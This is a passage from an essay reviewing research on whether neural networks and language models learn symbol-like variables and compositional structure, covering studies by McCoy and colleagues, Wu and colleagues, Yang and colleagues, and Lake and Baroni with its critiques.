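A network could pass all these tests with a separate, unrelated code for every pair, such as one for *Mary-as-object* and another for *Mary-as-subject*. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that features like these could not replace constituents. DISCOVER can fit such a code if its vectors are long enough, because $W$ can then store each pair individually.

McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some pairs out of the fit. For example, they fitted the code only to lists without C in third place and then used it on lists with C there. If the network's code for "C in third place" were unrelated to its codes for C elsewhere and for other letters in third place, the fit would give no clue to it. The best strategy would be to place the known letters and guess the order of the rest, which is right with probability

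$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

for $n$ missing pairs, or one time in six for three.

They first tried this on two artificial networks whose codes they already knew. One used a tensor product, and the other used a random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both almost perfectly when it had seen all the pairs, so a high score under those conditions is not evidence of systematic binding. When some pairs were missing, it still worked on the tensor product network but failed completely on the other.

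On the trained networks, the fits usually did much better than guessing when several pairs were missing. They did so for all seven language models, nearly all the letter networks, and GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks, all but arithmetic. The successful edits to arithmetic problems may therefore depend partly on separate codes for each number in each place.

The results for the language models also depended on a penalty that discourages the fit from using more dimensions than it needs. In one layer of Gemma, accuracy on examples with five missing pairs rose from 0 to 86 per cent when the researchers added the penalty. The penalty changes the fitted code and not the network, so it can't create a regularity that the network lacks, but the regularity is easy to miss without it.

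The networks had been trained on the missing pairs, which the researchers withheld only from the fit. The test therefore shows that the code for familiar combinations is regular, but not that a network would handle an unfamiliar one correctly. Networks often do poorly on unfamiliar combinations. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the codes only for combinations in the training data.

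### Variables in a small transformer

Storing a sentence is only part of what a symbol system does. A program also has to look up the value of a variable, sometimes by way of other variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to do this. A shortened example is:

`k=2`
`j=k`
`b=7`
`w=j`
`#w:`

The last line requires the value of `w`, which the network can find by going from `w` to `j`, then to `k`, then to 2. The real programs had 17 lines and chains of one to four steps, along with other chains that did not lead to the answer.

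The network learned in three stages. At first it had learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when it began giving the number on the first line or sometimes the second, which often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent. In the counting GRUs, by contrast, the count variable appeared as soon as performance began to improve. A network may go through a long stage of guessing only if its task offers a shortcut that is right about half the time.

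Wu and colleagues traced the chains by changing the number at the start of a chain in a second copy of the program, then copying activity from that run into the original run, one location at a time. When the answer came from a later line, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next as it passed through the middle layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses a common operation. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program in an early layer, a shortcut the network had learned before the general method and still used alongside it.

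Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions for numbers and 26 for variable names, out of 512, in the vectors for the right-hand sides of the assignments. Swapping the number directions between runs changed the answer as predicted 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping the name directions did so 87.08 per cent of the time. These subspaces therefore meet the definition of neural variables used for counters, though imperfectly.

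The network's rule may not extend to long chains. The researchers did not test chains longer than four steps, and each step seems to need a later layer, so a 12-layer network can probably follow only a limited number of steps. A program with a loop would not have this limit. The tracing is also incomplete for the longest chains tested, where the signal disappeared partway along.

### Rules over arbitrary words

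Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, much the same problem that the infants faced in Marcus's experiment. Each prompt contained two complete examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, made from random words, and a third example without its last word. Llama supplied the right word 95 per cent of the time.

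Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do this in sequence:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and mark the third word as a repeat of the first or of the second. In effect, they replace the word with the variable A or B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look at how the earlier examples ended and predict which variable comes next.
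3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example.

They tested the first two groups with pairs of prompts like these, where the syllables stand in for the random words:

- ABA: *ga ti ga*, *li na li*, *wo fe …*
- ABB: *ti ga ga*, *na li li*, *fe wo …*

The examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the right answer to both is *wo*. Copying the heads' outputs from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer at *wo* if the heads carry only the words, but make the first prompt continue as ABB and end in *fe* if they carry the variables. Copying the outputs of a fairly small number of heads shifted Llama towards *fe*. When the researchers disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had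 no such effect until almost all of them were disabled.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from the "induction heads" that earlier researchers found, which locate a previous occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.13. The correlation was much higher, 0.82, with heads known to produce "function vectors", which represent the task that a prompt sets.

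This is good evidence that Llama does more than match familiar words, but it comes from one model and two patterns, and the copying experiments used 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The variables are also not fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this may help explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about it.

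### A network that practised recombining

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni said they had addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by giving a transformer practice at recombination. They trained it on many small invented languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If `dax` means a red disc and `blicket` means "three times", then `dax blicket` means three red discs. The network received a few translated examples and a new phrase in one string, and had to translate the phrase. Because the meanings changed between languages, it had to work them out from the examples each time, with no further change to its weights.

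In the main test, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the network had to combine it with the operations. Lake and Baroni described their best network on this test as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the same network the same examples but tested it on other phrases, and they report failures at three levels.

The first is within a language. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, the network translated 51 correctly under every assignment of words to meanings, and it got 25 wrong under every assignment. Some failures were very close to successes. The network could handle a phrase of the form "$x$ surround $y$ after $z$ thrice" when $x$, $y$ and $z$ were all the new colour, but often failed when $x$ was a familiar one. "Surround" puts $x$ on both sides of $y$, "after" reverses the order of the two parts, and "thrice" repeats $z$. With a familiar colour $c$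 and the new colour $h$, the right answer is therefore

$$h\,h\,h\,c\,h\,c$$

The network gave this answer in 46 per cent of trials, and in 64 per cent when the examples came in random order, although the order shouldn't matter. Part of the shortfall may be due to ambiguity, because the phrase can also mean that $x$ surrounds everything after it. Counting that reading as correct raises the scores to 70 and 86 per cent, so 30 and 14 per cent of the answers fit neither reading.

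At the second level, Goodale and Mascarenhas compared versions of a language that differed only in which words went with which meanings. For the same phrase, with the examples in their original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. These would be the same problem for a system that treats colours as interchangeable symbols.

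At the third level, the network had to learn new rules. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word for "repeat $n$ times" when $n$ was in this range, though its accuracy fell as $n$ rose. When $n$ was 1 or 9, it couldn't learn the word, or even copy a translation already among its examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either. The counting GRUs had an easier test, since longer sequences gave them practice with the missing counts.

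The failures outside the training range are the most damaging of these results because ambiguous phrasing can't explain them. But the network is small and was trained only on this task, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't test people on their new phrases. They strongly suspect that people would do better, which is hard to doubt for "repeat four times", but people might well make mistakes on the longer phrases.

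Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, make the more modest claim that practice of this kind makes networks better at recombination, and that a gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever. They also consider perfect systematicity the wrong standard, because people taking Lake and Baroni's test used shortcuts that departed from the rules, and a network trained this way matched the variety of people's answers better than a purely symbolic model did.

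### Does systematic behaviour explain itself?

Goodale and Mascarenhas raise a further objection that would apply even to a network that never failed. They imagine a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list, and its behaviour would be systematic. But the list wouldn't explain why every mind that has one sentence has all four, since a list of three would be just as easy to store. An explanation has to refer to the parts, *a*, *b* and R. On this view, Lake and Baroni's test scores couldn't meet the challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could behave systematically.

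Studies of networks' internal workings partly answer this objection. If a network stores a sentence as bindings of words to roles, and its later layers respond to those bindings, then the same parts explain how it handles both "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John". This does not explain why networks develop such codes. McCoy and colleagues found them in four designs and in repeated training runs, so they are not an accident of one network. But this regularity is a result of training, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory in which systematicity follows from the design of the mind. Whether a reliable result of learning counts as an explanation depends on whether human systematicity is learned, which none of these experiments tests.

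### Positions on symbols today

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think that theories of the mind can do without symbols, which are at best a rough summary of what a network does, as McClelland has argued. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues defend "limitivism", which they trace to Smolensky. On this view, networks approximate symbol systems and would match them exactly only in an ideal limit, such as unlimited training or no noise.

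Their evidence against elimination is that editing a model's symbols can change its answers. They argue against exact implementation because about one edit in ten fails and because fitted codes can work better than the original vectors. The failed edits are ambiguous, since slightly wrong roles could also cause them, just as a slightly wrong alignment can make a swap of Count fail. The result with the fitted codes is harder to explain this way, because a poor choice of roles should make the reconstructions worse.

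Yang and colleagues think their results support two claims usually made by opposite sides of the debate. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they think abstract reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing. But they reject the idea that it has to be innate, because Llama acquired it from training. They add that the transformer's design may have helped, since attention already compares tokens with one another and separates the information used to find an item from the item itself.

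Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols as a way to describe the problem a system solves (the psychologist David Marr's "computational level"), but not necessarily the procedure it follows (his "algorithmic level"). Grammar, logic and arithmetic describe problems that people and networks both face, and a network trained on sentences or computer code is learning to approximate the symbolic system that produced them. This doesn't show that the network manipulates symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues argue that solving such problems no longer shows that people do either. Flexible recombination of ideas used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind, but it can't if networks without built-in symbols do it too. This position is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' findings, and McCoy is an author of both papers. Experiments inside the network are needed to find out whether its procedure is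 also symbolic.

Much of the symbolic structure that networks use may also lie outside them, in language and written notation. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models owe their broad reasoning ability to natural language, a symbolic medium that makes inference manageable by leaving out most of the detail in a situation. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) takes the more traditional connectionist view that people and networks both find formal reasoning difficult, so they write symbols down, work on them in small steps, and gradually learn to do some of the steps internally.

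The essay's main example is mathematics. In 2026 a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and another disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for about 80. AI systems also wrote proofs that passed proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step against fixed rules. These results show that systems built on neural networks can produce long, exact symbolic arguments that no one had found before, so critics can no longer reasonably object that such systems are unable to do symbolic tasks.

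A proof checker tests only the finished argument, so a correct proof doesn't show how the system produced it. The same proof could come from internal variables, from learned intuition with many discarded attempts, or from programs that the model wrote and ran. The essay favours intuition, and notes that Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad did better in 2025, when it reasoned in ordinary language, than in 2024, when it had to work in Lean. But ordinary language and equations are also made of symbols, so the comparison can't show whether the model uses symbols internally as well. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal activity while it works on a proof, as they have done with lists, short programs and counts.
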